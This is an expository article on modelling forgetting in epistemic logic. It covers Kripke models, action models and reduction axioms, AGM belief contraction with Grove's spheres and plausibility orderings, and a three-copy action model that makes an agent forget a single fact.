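# Forgetting in epistemic logic: modelling the loss of knowledge with possible worlds and action models

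## How do possible-worlds models represent knowledge and its change?

Epistemic logic studies statements about what agents know and believe. Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p" and study which such statements follow from which others and how new information changes them. Most work on change concerns learning, in which an agent comes to know more, for example by hearing an announcement or looking at a card. In forgetting, an agent who knew that p was true no longer knows it, although p is still true.

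*Introspective Forgetting*, by Hans van Ditmarsch, Andreas Herzig, Jérôme Lang and Pierre Marquis, gives the example of an office key. You once knew which key fits the office door, but now you don't, and you know that you don't. Suppose there are two keys, and let p be the proposition that the large one fits. Before the loss, Kp is true. Afterwards, ¬Kp and ¬K¬p are true, and so is K(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p), because you are aware of your ignorance. A formal account of forgetting has to describe an action that leads from the first state to the second.

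### Worlds and arrows

The usual way to give K a meaning goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. An agent's information leaves open various ways things might be, and she knows whatever is true in all of them. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, turn this into a definition. A Kripke model consists of a set of possible worlds, a relation between worlds for each agent, and a valuation, which fixes at each world which atoms are true. An atom is a basic statement with no logical parts, such as p. If the relation leads from world w to world v, then v is accessible from w: an agent who is in w considers v possible. The clause for knowledge reads:

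Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Two worlds are enough for the office key. At u the large key fits, at v the small one does, and arrows show accessibility.

```
Before     u: p ⟲            v: ¬p ⟲

After      u: p ⟲  <------>  v: ¬p ⟲
```

The large key fits, so u is the actual world in both drawings. In the upper drawing, the only arrow from u returns to u, where p is true, so Kp is true at u. In the lower drawing, arrows from u reach both worlds. Kp is false at u because p is false at v, and K¬p is false at u because ¬p is false at u itself. Arrows from v also reach both worlds, so ¬Kp is true at v as well. ¬Kp is therefore true at every world the agent considers possible, which makes K¬Kp true. The lower drawing captures all of the story except that the agent once knew p, because a Kripke model represents a single moment and keeps no record of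 earlier knowledge. Only a comparison of the two drawings shows that the agent has lost knowledge.

The clause for K makes the agent a perfect reasoner. She knows every logical truth, and if she knows both q and q → p, she knows p. This idealisation also applies to forgetting. Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forgetting complex propositions* that an agent who forgets the truth value of a statement also forgets it for every logically equivalent statement. She also cannot forget p while she still knows both q and q → p, so forgetting one thing may force her to forget others.

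Becoming ignorant of p is different from becoming unaware of it. Someone who has become unaware of the office key no longer has the question in mind, so she would not say that she does not know the answer. The Kripke models above cannot represent her. K(p ∨ ¬p) is true at every world of every model, so the agent always knows at least that the large key fits or does not. To model unawareness, logicians have to add something, such as a list of the atoms the agent has in mind. Fernández–Duque and colleagues leave unawareness out and treat forgetting only as the loss of a truth value. *Introspective Forgetting* likewise deals with agents who become ignorant and know it.

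Both drawings satisfy the conditions of S5, the usual logic of knowledge. In an S5 model, accessibility is an equivalence relation, which means that every world has an arrow to itself, every arrow has a return arrow, and if arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, then an arrow also leads from w to u. These conditions guarantee that whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ), that if she knows something, she knows that she knows it (Kφ → KKφ), and that if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ).

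Beliefs, for which logicians write B in place of K, can be false. Suppose the model has the same two worlds, but its only arrows go from u to v and from v to itself. At u the large key fits, but the agent considers only v possible, so she wrongly believes that the key does not fit. This model satisfies KD45, the usual logic of belief, which keeps both kinds of introspection but replaces the requirement that knowledge be true with the weaker requirement that beliefs be consistent. Seriality, the condition that every world has an accessible world, ensures this consistency. If the arrow out of u were removed, no world would be accessible from u. Bφ would then hold at u for every φ, because there would be no accessible world where φ is false, and the agent would believe both p and ¬p.

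Different models can represent the same information. For example, one model might have a single world where p is true, with an arrow to itself, and another might have two worlds where p is true, with all possible arrows between them. In both, the agent knows p, knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Two models are bisimilar if worlds of one can be paired with worlds of the other so that the actual worlds are paired, paired worlds agree on all atoms, and every arrow out of one member of a pair has a counterpart out of the other, leading again to paired worlds. No formula about facts and knowledge distinguishes bisimilar models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* adds that if each world has finitely many outgoing arrows, two models that no formula distinguishes are bisimilar.

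In the upper drawing no arrow joins u to v, so erasing v does not affect any formula at u. An agent who knows that the large key fits is therefore in the same position as an agent whose model contains no world where it does not fit. Any account of forgetting that treats bisimilar models alike must add the possibility that the key does not fit, because the model may not already contain it.

### Learning as the deletion of worlds

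The simplest change to a Kripke model is a public announcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), the announcement is truthful and all agents trust it completely, so they discard the worlds where it is false and the arrows to and from those worlds. The formula [F!]G means that G is true after F is announced. It is true at a world w if F is false at w, since nobody could then truthfully announce F, or if G is true at w in the remaining model.

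If a caretaker tells the forgetful agent that the large key fits, world v disappears, the arrow from u to itself remains, and Kp is true again.

Deleting worlds can destroy one kind of knowledge, an agent's knowledge of her own ignorance. Before the caretaker spoke, the agent knew that she did not know p. Afterwards she knows p, so she no longer knows that she doesn't. An announcement can even make itself false. "The large key fits and you don't know it" (p ∧ ¬Kp) may be true when the caretaker says it, but it is false once the agent has taken it in. Logicians call this a Moore sentence. *Positive Announcements* (2018) calls formulas positive if they contain only atoms, negated atoms, "and", "or" and K, and includes the lemma that a positive formula, once true, stays true after every public announcement. Because Kp is positive but ¬Kp is not, an announcement can remove the agent's knowledge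 of her ignorance but not her knowledge of which key fits.

### Uncertainty about events

Public announcements are a narrow class of events, because everyone hears them and knows that everyone else does. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki proposed a more general method that also represents an agent's uncertainty about which event is taking place. It does this with a graph with arrows, the same way possible-worlds models represent her uncertainty about which world is actual. They called the graph of events an action model.

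Van Ditmarsch and Kooi, in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use a version of action models that also covers changes of fact. It consists of a finite set of events and a relation for each agent that specifies which events she considers possible when a given event occurs. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), a formula that must be true for the event to happen. It also has a postcondition post(e)(p) for every atom p, a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it. For nearly all atoms the postcondition is the atom itself, which means no change. If the atom q stands for "the light is on", flipping the light switch has the postcondition ¬q for q, so the flip reverses q's truth value.

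Product update combines a Kripke model with an action model to give the model after the action:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) such that pre(e) is true at w.
- An arrow leads from (w, e) to (v, f) if one leads from w to v in the old model and another from e to f in the action model.
- The atom p is true at (w, e) if post(e)(p) was true at w.

In an example from van Ditmarsch and Kooi, a coin lies under a cup, and neither Anne nor Bill knows which side is up. Let p be the proposition that the coin shows heads, which is true. The Kripke model has two worlds, heads and tails, and both people have arrows from each world to itself and to the other. Anne then lifts the cup and looks, but Bill does not notice. The action model has an event "look" with precondition p, and an event "skip", in which nothing happens, with a precondition that is always true. Neither event changes the truth value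 of any atom. When "look" occurs, Anne considers only "look" possible and Bill considers only "skip" possible. When "skip" occurs, both consider only "skip" possible.

Two worlds and two events make four pairs. The pair (tails, look) drops out, because p is false at tails and Anne cannot see heads there. The arrows between the other three follow from the second rule.

| New world | p | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible |
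|---|---|---|---|
| (heads, look), actual | true | (heads, look) | (heads, skip), (tails, skip) |
| (heads, skip) | true | (heads, skip), (tails, skip) | (heads, skip), (tails, skip) |
| (tails, skip) | false | (heads, skip), (tails, skip) | (heads, skip), (tails, skip) |

In the actual world, Anne now knows that the coin shows heads. Bill still doesn't know which side it shows, and he wrongly believes that Anne doesn't either, because she doesn't know in either of the worlds he considers possible. His arrows no longer lead back to the actual world, and the model, which began in S5, now has KD45 beliefs. Two worlds in the table, (heads, look) and (heads, skip), have the same facts and differ only in what Anne knows.

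A public announcement of F is an action model with a single event that has precondition F, changes no atom, and is accessible from itself for every agent.

### Reduction axioms

One can also find out what an agent will know after an action without drawing the new model. A reduction axiom is an equivalence that rewrites a statement about the situation after an action as a statement about the situation before it. Write [U,e]φ for "φ is true after event e of action model U". The axioms for atoms, negation, "and" and knowledge are:

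- [U,e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e)(p))
- [U,e]¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[U,e]φ)
- [U,e](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([U,e]φ ∧ [U,e]ψ)
- [U,e]Kφ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of K[U,f]φ for all events f accessible from e)

By the last axiom, the agent will know φ after e if and only if she already knows, of each event that she will consider possible, that it would make φ true. In every axiom, the action precedes a simpler formula on the right-hand side than on the left, so applying the axioms repeatedly moves the action inwards until it reaches the atoms and disappears. For the caretaker's announcement, [p!]Kp becomes p → K[p!]p and then p → K(p → p), which is a logical truth. Announcing that the large key fits therefore always produces the knowledge that it does.

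Each formula about updates has an equivalent without them, so adding the axioms that give these equivalents to a complete proof system for plain knowledge yields a complete system for knowledge and its change. This technique does not always work for common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some statements about common knowledge after an announcement have no equivalent without announcements. This problem does not arise for a single agent's forgetting.

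### Why factual knowledge survives

In the coin example, the action model gave Anne knowledge and did not change what Bill knew about the facts. If the events change no atom, no choice of events and arrows can remove knowledge of the facts. Suppose Kp is true at w, event e can occur there, and no postcondition changes p.

If the agent considers a world (v, f) possible from (w, e) after the update, then v was accessible from w in the old model, by the rule for arrows. Since Kp was true at w, p was true at v. Event f does not change p, so p is true at (v, f). This holds for every world accessible from (w, e), so Kp is true at (w, e).

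The reduction axioms give the same result. If p is unchanged, [U,e]Kp reduces to an implication from pre(e) to a conjunction of statements of the form K(pre(f) → p), each of which follows from Kp. The same argument works for any compound of atoms in place of p.

The proof relies on two features of product update: every new arrow comes from an old one, and every new world inherits the truth values of its atoms from an old world. The update can only copy worlds the agent already considered possible, so if none of those was a ¬p-world, none of the copies is. *Refinement Modal Logic* (Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2012) calls the resulting model a refinement. As with a bisimilar model, every arrow in a refinement must match one in the original, but arrows in the original may lack counterparts in the refinement. On finite models, every update without postconditions produces a refinement,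 and every refinement is bisimilar to the result of updating with some action model. Such updates can therefore remove possibilities in any pattern, but they can never restore a factual possibility that the agent has ruled out.

A public announcement can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) describes Alice, who believes that she locked her office door and then hears from Bob, whom she trusts, that it was open. If we model his remark as a public announcement, Alice comes to believe that the door was open, but by the proof above she also still believes that it was not. No world makes both true, so she has no accessible worlds left, seriality fails, and she believes everything. Knowledge cannot become inconsistent in this way, because a knowing agent always considers the actual world possible, and a true announcement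 never deletes it.

In a second version of the story, Bob says only that the door *might* be open, and Alice should suspend judgment. This is much closer to forgetting, and the standard update fails here too, because it cannot restore a world that Alice has excluded. One well-known remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility, so that a believer treats some worlds as unlikely without excluding them.

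Postconditions also allow knowledge to be lost, because the last step of the proof fails when events can change facts. Suppose Anne knows p, that the coin shows heads. Bill then flips it unseen, and Anne cannot tell this event from one in which nothing happens. The one world she considered possible, heads, yields two new ones. She considers both possible, and p is false at (heads, flip) but true at (heads, skip), so she now knows neither p nor ¬p.

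Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that updates with such events can turn any finite model into one bisimilar to any other finite model, under two mild conditions: the models may differ on only finitely many atoms, and any agent with consistent beliefs at the end must have had them at the start. They regard the theorem as both strong and weak, because it means that the agents' present information places no constraint on what can happen next. The theorem does imply that some update turns a model in which an agent knows which key opens her office into one in which she has forgotten. But Anne lost her knowledge because Bill really turned the coin over, whereas the lock on the office door has not changed. An event that represents forgetting has to create the same doubt without changing the fact that the large key fits.

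## Why does belief contraction rank worlds, and can knowledge do the same?

Before logicians modelled forgetting, they had a theory of how an agent can come to doubt a fact that has not changed. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an account of belief change now known by their initials, AGM. One of its operations, contraction, removes a belief without replacing it with its negation. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, gives the example of a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is guilty because he confessed. If she discovers that someone extorted the confession, she may stop believing that he is guilty without coming to believe that he is innocent. She is then in a similar position to the agent who has forgotten her office key and knows neither p nor ¬p.

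### Choosing what to give up

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set Γ of sentences that contains all its logical consequences, so Γ = Cn(Γ). Giving up one belief usually means giving up others that imply it, and there is often more than one way to do this.

Suppose the office contains a filing cabinet, and the door and the cabinet each have a lock that takes one of the agent's two keys, possibly the same one. Let p again be "the large key fits the office door", and let q be "the small key fits the cabinet". An agent who believes p and q also believes p ↔ q, which follows from them. If she gives up p, she must also give up at least one of q and p ↔ q, because together they imply p, but logic does not determine which.

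An agent's belief set Γ doesn't determine how the agent will revise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) compares Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are p and p ↔ q, and he infers q from them. Their belief sets are the same, but when they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

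AGM does not make this choice for the agent. It sets conditions that every reasonable way of choosing should meet. Write Γ ÷ φ for the beliefs that remain after contraction by φ, and Γ + φ for Cn(Γ ∪ {φ}), the result of adding φ. There are six basic postulates:

- **Closure:** the agent believes everything that follows from her remaining beliefs. Γ ÷ φ = Cn(Γ ÷ φ)
- **Success:** she no longer believes φ, unless φ is a logical truth. If φ ∉ Cn(∅), then φ ∉ Cn(Γ ÷ φ)
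- **Inclusion:** she gains no new beliefs. Γ ÷ φ ⊆ Γ
- **Vacuity:** if she did not believe φ, nothing changes. If φ ∉ Cn(Γ), then Γ ÷ φ = Γ
- **Extensionality:** giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. If φ ↔ ψ ∈ Cn(∅), then Γ ÷ φ = Γ ÷ ψ
- **Recovery:** if she adds φ again, she regains all her old beliefs. Γ ⊆ (Γ ÷ φ) + φ

One construction that satisfies all six postulates takes the largest subsets of Γ that do not imply φ, selects the best of them, and keeps the sentences they have in common. If p and q are the only atoms, the agent with the two keys has two such subsets, Cn({q}) and Cn({p ↔ q}). If she selects just one, she keeps either q or p ↔ q. If she selects both, she keeps only p → q and its consequences. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates if and only if it has this form.

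### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most controversial postulate. In one counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (p) and a daughter (q). A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child (p ∨ q). A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although only the novel supported this.

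This happens because the reader never gave up a conditional. Recovery is equivalent to requiring that, when she gives up φ, she keeps φ → ψ for every old belief ψ. So while she doubts that Cleopatra had any children, she still believes that if Cleopatra had any, they included a son and a daughter.

A defender of recovery could answer that the reader should have given up more than p ∨ q. Once she knew that the book was fiction, she had no grounds for that conditional either. But Γ does not record which beliefs depend on which others. Some logicians therefore replace Γ with a belief base, a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. Suppose the reader's base is {p, q}. Contraction by p ∨ q removes both sentences, and adding p ∨ q later restores neither.

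Dropping recovery while keeping belief sets is harder. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an operation under which a belief survives the loss of another only if the agent holds it more firmly. For any two beliefs, giving up at least one of them therefore means losing the other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there must be at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible and describes the search for a better operation as still open.

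The dispute matters more when an agent loses a belief φ and puts nothing in its place, as in forgetting, than when she learns that φ is false. If she learns that φ is false, she can contract by φ and then add ¬φ. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) reports a theorem by Gärdenfors that this procedure meets the basic postulates for revising beliefs even if the contraction violates recovery.

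### Grove's spheres

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, gave AGM a possible-worlds semantics. A belief set corresponds to the set of worlds where all its sentences are true, so an agent who considers more worlds possible has fewer beliefs. Imagine the worlds compatible with her beliefs as a disc, surrounded by larger and larger discs that take in less and less plausible worlds. To contract by φ, find the smallest disc that contains a world where φ is false, and add all the ¬φ-worlds in that disc:

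worlds after contraction by φ = old belief worlds ∪ most plausible ¬φ-worlds

Vacuity holds because, if φ is false at one of the old belief worlds, the smallest such disc is the one in the middle, and nothing changes. Recovery also holds because, if the agent believed φ, contraction adds only ¬φ-worlds, and adding φ again deletes exactly those worlds.

There are four ways the two keys might fit the two locks. The agent believes that each key has its own lock, as p and q imply. The large key might instead open both locks, but p is true in that case, so this world plays no part when she contracts by p. In the other two worlds p is false. The outcome depends on how she ranks them:

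| Most plausible world without p | Worlds after contraction | Strongest remaining belief |
|---|---|---|
| The small key opens both locks (¬p, q) | (p, q), (¬p, q) | q |
| The keys are the other way round (¬p, ¬q) | (p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | p ↔ q |
| These two worlds tie | (p, q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) | p → q |

In every row the agent stops believing p without starting to believe ¬p. She keeps q if she thinks a single key for both locks is the most likely alternative, and she loses q if she thinks it more likely that she has mixed up the keys. Abe and Bob differ in the same way, since Abe's ranking makes him keep q and Bob's makes him keep p ↔ q.

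Adding every ¬p-world would avoid the ranking, but the agent would then keep only those old beliefs that follow from ¬p. This looks harmless in the table, where the tie adds every ¬p-world but there are only two atoms. Suppose the agent also believes r, that her office is on the second floor. In some ¬p-worlds the office is on another floor, so a doubt about a key would make her lose r as well and keep only p → r.

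The six basic postulates do not require a ranking, however, because they allow the agent to select ¬φ-worlds separately for each φ. For example, she might add only the world with the keys the other way round when she gives up p ∧ q, but only the world where the small key opens both locks when she gives up p. Both worlds were available each time, so she has reversed her preference between them.

Two further postulates rule this out. Conjunctive overlap states that if the agent would keep a belief when giving up φ and also when giving up ψ, she keeps it when giving up φ ∧ ψ. Conjunctive inclusion states that if she loses φ when giving up φ ∧ ψ, then every belief she keeps in doing so is one she would also keep when giving up φ alone. The reversal violates conjunctive inclusion. When she gives up p ∧ q, she loses p but keeps p ↔ q, yet she loses p ↔ q when she gives up p. The contractions defined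 by Grove's spheres are exactly those that satisfy all eight postulates. (Grove's proof contained a mistake, which *On An Error In Grove's Proof* repairs in two ways.) The ranking therefore makes the agent's choices consistent across everything she might give up.

Gärdenfors ranked sentences instead of worlds and obtained exactly the same contractions. He ranked them by entrenchment, which reflects how useful they are in inquiry and how reluctantly the agent would give them up. In *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures*, Straccia and Casini (2024) start from a probability distribution over worlds and choose the contraction that leaves the agent with the least surprising beliefs, where a less probable sentence is more surprising. They show that this method can produce every AGM contraction.

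### Plausibility models

In AGM, the ranking is an addition to the belief set. Dynamic epistemic logic uses it to define belief in the first place. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, base their account of belief change on epistemic plausibility models. Van Benthem and Smets define such a model as a Kripke model with an S5 accessibility relation for knowledge and, for each agent, a plausibility ordering of the worlds that are accessible from one another. Any two such worlds are comparable, and every non-empty set of them has most plausible members. Write B(φ | ψ) for the belief that φ on condition that ψ. The clause for K stays the same, and the clauses for belief are:

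- Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at the most plausible worlds accessible from w.
- B(φ | ψ) is true at w if and only if φ is true at the most plausible accessible worlds where ψ is true.

In *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, van Benthem (2007) gives the example of believing that his train will get him home on time, although he doesn't strictly know that it won't fly off the tracks. He finds worlds where the train stays on the rails more plausible than those where it flies off, and of the worlds where it stays on, he finds those where it is punctual more plausible than those where it is delayed. If he learns that he will be late, he can fall back on the next most plausible worlds, where the train is late but still on its rails. A KD45 model of his beliefs has arrows only to the worlds where the train is punctual, so it doesn't represent what he would believe if he learned it would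 be late.

Contraction by φ in a plausibility model makes the most plausible ¬φ-worlds as plausible as the most plausible worlds overall, although Belardinelli and Zhang prove that the usual update rule cannot always achieve this. Afterwards, the agent should still believe a factual statement ψ if and only if Bψ and B(ψ | ¬φ) were both true beforehand. This is Grove's rule again, because ψ has to hold both in the old belief worlds and in the most plausible ¬φ-worlds.

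Bonanno obtains a similar condition without a plausibility ordering. His models contain a belief relation and a selection function of the kind that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used to analyse conditionals. For a state s and a non-empty set E of states, the function picks out the members of E closest to s. The conditional ¬φ > ψ, "if φ were false, ψ would be true", holds at s if ψ is true at all the ¬φ-states closest to s. Bonanno then defines contraction as follows:

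ψ ∈ Γ ÷ φ if and only if Bψ ∧ B(¬φ > ψ)

The agent with the two keys still believes q after giving up p if she believes that the small key would fit the cabinet even if the large one did not fit the office. Success holds because p is false in every closest ¬p-state, so she never keeps p. Vacuity holds because Bonanno requires that if the agent already considers some ¬φ-states possible, the selection function chooses the closest ¬φ-states from among them. Everything she believes is true in those states, so she loses no beliefs. Bonanno proves that the definition always yields contractions that satisfy the eight AGM postulates, and that every AGM contraction can be obtained this way from some model.

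His definition also gives him a defence of recovery. He concedes that the postulate is open to question if contraction represents an actual change of mind. But on his reading, Γ ÷ φ contains what the agent believes both outright and on the supposition that φ is false. When she drops the supposition, she naturally returns to her original beliefs. This defence doesn't apply to the reader of the Cleopatra novel, who really has changed her mind, or to an agent who has forgotten something.

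### Can an agent rank worlds she knows are not actual?

Fernández-Duque and colleagues accept plausibility orderings for belief but not for knowledge. They argue that a believer needs an ordering to have beliefs at all, since she believes what is true in the most plausible worlds. The same ordering ranks the worlds she disbelieves but has not discarded, so contraction can use it. But someone who knows p has discarded the ¬p-worlds. Her knowledge depends only on which worlds remain, so it does not rank the discarded worlds by how close they are to being actual.

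This holds in plausibility models. In the drawing of the office key before the loss, the agent knows p at u, and v is not accessible. To contract by p, we need the most plausible accessible ¬p-worlds, but there are none. B(ψ | ¬p) is then true for every ψ, including p, because no world can make it false. Every belief therefore passes the test Bψ ∧ B(ψ | ¬p), so the agent still believes p.

Extending the ordering to v does not help, because van Benthem and Smets allow two worlds to be compared in plausibility only if the agent cannot tell them apart. If v is ranked relative to u, it is accessible from u, and Kp is false. If discarded worlds all have probability zero, as impossible worlds do for Straccia and Casini, probability cannot rank them either.

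One natural reply is that people do have opinions about what would be true if something they know were false. Van Benthem gives the example of a card player who knows that the pack has 52 cards, though someone might have swapped the king of hearts for Bill Clinton's visiting card. He calls this worry morbid and sets it aside, but the player presumably thinks one missing card is more likely than thirty. Similarly, an agent who knows which key opens her office may be sure that if it didn't, the other one would.

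Bonanno's definition makes this reply precise. He requires only that the belief relation be serial, and every S5 relation is serial. We can therefore read B as K and let the selection function pick out states that the agent has ruled out. She would keep ψ after losing p if Kψ ∧ K(¬p > ψ) held before, and the result would satisfy the AGM postulates. So we can coherently rank worlds that an agent knows are not actual, but we have to add the ranking to the model separately because it does not follow from what she knows.

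Weakening the notion of knowledge also supports the reply. Van Benthem and Smets say that an agent safely believes φ if φ is true in every accessible world at least as plausible as the actual one. No true information about the facts can then overturn her belief in a factual φ. Baltag and Smets relate safe belief to what the philosopher Keith Lehrer called indefeasible knowledge. If v is accessible from u but less plausible, the agent at u safely believes that the large key fits, and contraction can promote v because v has a rank.

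This notion lacks one of the properties of S5 knowledge, that an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. At v, the large key doesn't fit, so the agent does not safely believe that it fits. But she considers u more plausible, and at u she does safely believe it. So at v she lacks the safe belief but does not safely believe that she lacks it. Whether an agent ranks worlds that she "knows" are not actual therefore depends partly on how strong a sense of knowledge is meant. The argument of Fernández–Duque and colleagues holds for the strong sense, in which the agent has discarded those worlds.

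Even where a ranking is available, it may be the wrong one for forgetting. Suppose an agent knows that the large key opens the office (p) and the other key opens the cabinet (q), and thinks that if p were false, the keys would probably be swapped. If this opinion governed what she forgets, she would lose q whenever she lost p. Yet she could easily forget which key opens the office and still remember which one opens the cabinet. Her opinion concerns what to conclude if p is false, and forgetting p gives her no evidence that it is false. Contraction is a policy for a rational agent who has found a reason to doubt something, and its postulates specify which beliefs are worth keeping, whereas someone who forgets does not choose what to keep. One could rank worlds by how easily forgetting might make them possible for her again, but that ranking would be a hypothesis about her memory and could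 not be derived from her knowledge or her sense of what is plausible.

A theory of forgetting that doesn't use a ranking must still specify which ¬p-worlds the agent starts to consider possible. If she considered all of them possible, she would forget which floor her office is on along with the key. The worlds she already considers possible are a better starting point, because everything else she knows is true in all of them.

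## How can an action model make an agent forget a single fact?

One way to make an agent doubt p is to copy the worlds she considers possible and make p false in the copies. If p is a fact about a key, she forgets it but still remembers that her office is on the second floor, because that remains true in the copies. The idea comes from *Introspective forgetting* (van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, 2009), which first appeared as a conference paper in 2008.

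### Three copies of the model

The action model has three events, and each event produces one copy of the Kripke model:

| Event | p afterwards | Every other atom afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| skip | as before | as before |
| t | true | as before |
| f | false | as before |

The events have no real preconditions, so each can happen at every world and the update removes no worlds. The agent cannot tell the three events apart, so arrows lead from each event to all three. Skip is the event that really happens, so the actual world stays in the unchanged copy and the large key still fits.

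When an agent forgets, the facts don't change, but the agent considers it possible that they have. This is the reverse of the coin example, in which Bill secretly turned over the coin and Anne considered it possible that nothing had happened.

*Introspective Forgetting* illustrates the construction with an agent who knows p but not q. Let p again be "the large key fits the office door" and q "the small key fits the cabinet", and suppose both are true. Before she forgets p, the agent considers two worlds possible, and afterwards she considers six possible:

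```
Before    u: p, q               v: p, ¬q

After     (u, skip): p, q       (v, skip): p, ¬q
          (u, t):    p, q       (v, t):    p, ¬q
          (u, f):    ¬p, q      (v, f):    ¬p, ¬q
```

In both drawings, every world has arrows to all worlds, including itself. The actual world is u before the action and (u, skip) afterwards. The agent no longer knows p, because p is false at (u, f) and (v, f). She doesn't know ¬p either, because p is true at the actual world. She is as ignorant of q as she was before.

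The worlds produced by t duplicate those produced by skip, because p was already true at both u and v. The model in the lower drawing is therefore bisimilar to one with four worlds, one for each combination of truth values for p and q. If the agent had known ¬p instead, f would have produced the duplicates. Because the action model includes both t and f, it works whether she knew p or ¬p.

### What the agent knows afterwards

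Write [‡p]φ for "φ is true after the agent forgets whether p". (The 2008 version writes this as [Fg(p)]φ, according to *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014); the sign ‡ is from Fernández–Duque and colleagues.) Write [t]φ for "φ is true at this world's copy under t", and [f]φ likewise. Let ⊤ be a statement that is always true and ⊥ one that is always false. Without real preconditions, the general reduction axioms for action models become quite short:

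- [‡p]q ↔ q, for every atom q and also for p itself
- [‡p]¬φ ↔ ¬[‡p]φ
- [‡p](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([‡p]φ ∧ [‡p]ψ)
- [‡p]Kφ ↔ K([‡p]φ ∧ [t]φ ∧ [f]φ)

The axioms for t and f are the same, except that [t]p ↔ ⊤ and [f]p ↔ ⊥. Arrows lead from every copy to all three copies, so the axioms for [t]Kφ and [f]Kφ have the same right-hand side as the one for [‡p]Kφ. Together with the axioms for plain knowledge, these axioms give a sound and complete logic of forgetting.

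By the first axiom, forgetting changes no facts, not even p. The last axiom determines what the agent knows. To find out whether she will still know p, apply it to Kp and then replace each of the three parts by its equivalent:

[‡p]Kp ↔ K([‡p]p ∧ [t]p ∧ [f]p) ↔ K(p ∧ ⊤ ∧ ⊥) ↔ K⊥

K⊥ is true only at a world with no accessible worlds. Serial models have no such worlds, so in them the agent never knows p after forgetting it. For ¬p, the calculation gives K(¬p ∧ ⊥ ∧ ⊤), which is also equivalent to K⊥. So [‡p](¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) is always true on serial models.

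The agent also knows that she doesn't know whether p. For K(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) to hold afterwards, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p must be true in all three copies of every world she considered possible. This condition is met because [t]Kp and [f]Kp reduce to K⊥, just as [‡p]Kp does. The argument does not assume that the agent is introspective, so it applies even if she often fails to notice what she doesn't know.

Fernández-Duque and colleagues show that inconsistent belief is the only exception. An agent with no accessible worlds still has none after forgetting, so she goes on believing everything. They also note that the construction preserves the usual conditions on accessibility, so if the agent's model satisfied S5 or KD45 before forgetting, it still does afterwards.

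For a purely factual statement φ, there is an even simpler test. Let φ(⊤) be the result of replacing p by ⊤ throughout φ, and φ(⊥) the result of replacing it by ⊥. Then:

[‡p]Kφ ↔ K(φ(⊤) ∧ φ(⊥))

The unchanged copy adds no further requirement, because at each of its worlds φ has the same truth value as either φ(⊤) or φ(⊥). So the agent will know φ after forgetting p if and only if she already knows that φ would hold whether p were true or false. In the example, she knew p ∨ q because she knew p. Replacing p by ⊤ gives a logical truth, and replacing it by ⊥ gives q, so she will know p ∨ q afterwards only if she knew q before. With p ↔ q, the replacements give q and ¬q, which cannot both be true, so she never knows p ↔ q after forgetting p.

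When an agent who knows both p and q gives up p, contraction needs a ranking to decide whether she keeps q or p ↔ q. If she instead forgets p through the three-copy action model, she always keeps q and loses p ↔ q.

The action model contains no ordering, but its result depends on which statements are atoms. Suppose we describe the same keys and locks with the atoms p and r, where r is "the two locks take different keys" (previously expressed as p ↔ q). An agent who knows p and r and then forgets p still knows that the locks take different keys, but no longer knows that the small key fits the cabinet. With the atoms p and q, she still knew that the small key fits the cabinet, but no longer knew that the locks take different keys. The choice of atoms therefore determines what she still knows after forgetting p. The atoms p and q seem a harmless choice for the office key, since someone who forgets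 which key opens one door usually remembers which key opens another.

### Knowledge that does not involve p

The factual test shows that the agent keeps her factual knowledge about other atoms. *Introspective Forgetting* has the more general result that [‡p]φ ↔ φ is valid if p does not occur in φ, even if φ is about what the agent knows. For example, if she knew that she did not know q, she still knows this after forgetting p.

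To see why, pair each old world w with its three copies. Paired worlds agree on every atom except p. If an arrow leads from w to v, arrows lead from each copy of w to each copy of v, and there are no others. The old and new models are thus bisimilar in all respects except the truth value of p, so a formula can tell them apart only if it mentions p. (Logicians use the same relation, bisimilarity except for one atom, to define quantifiers over atoms.)

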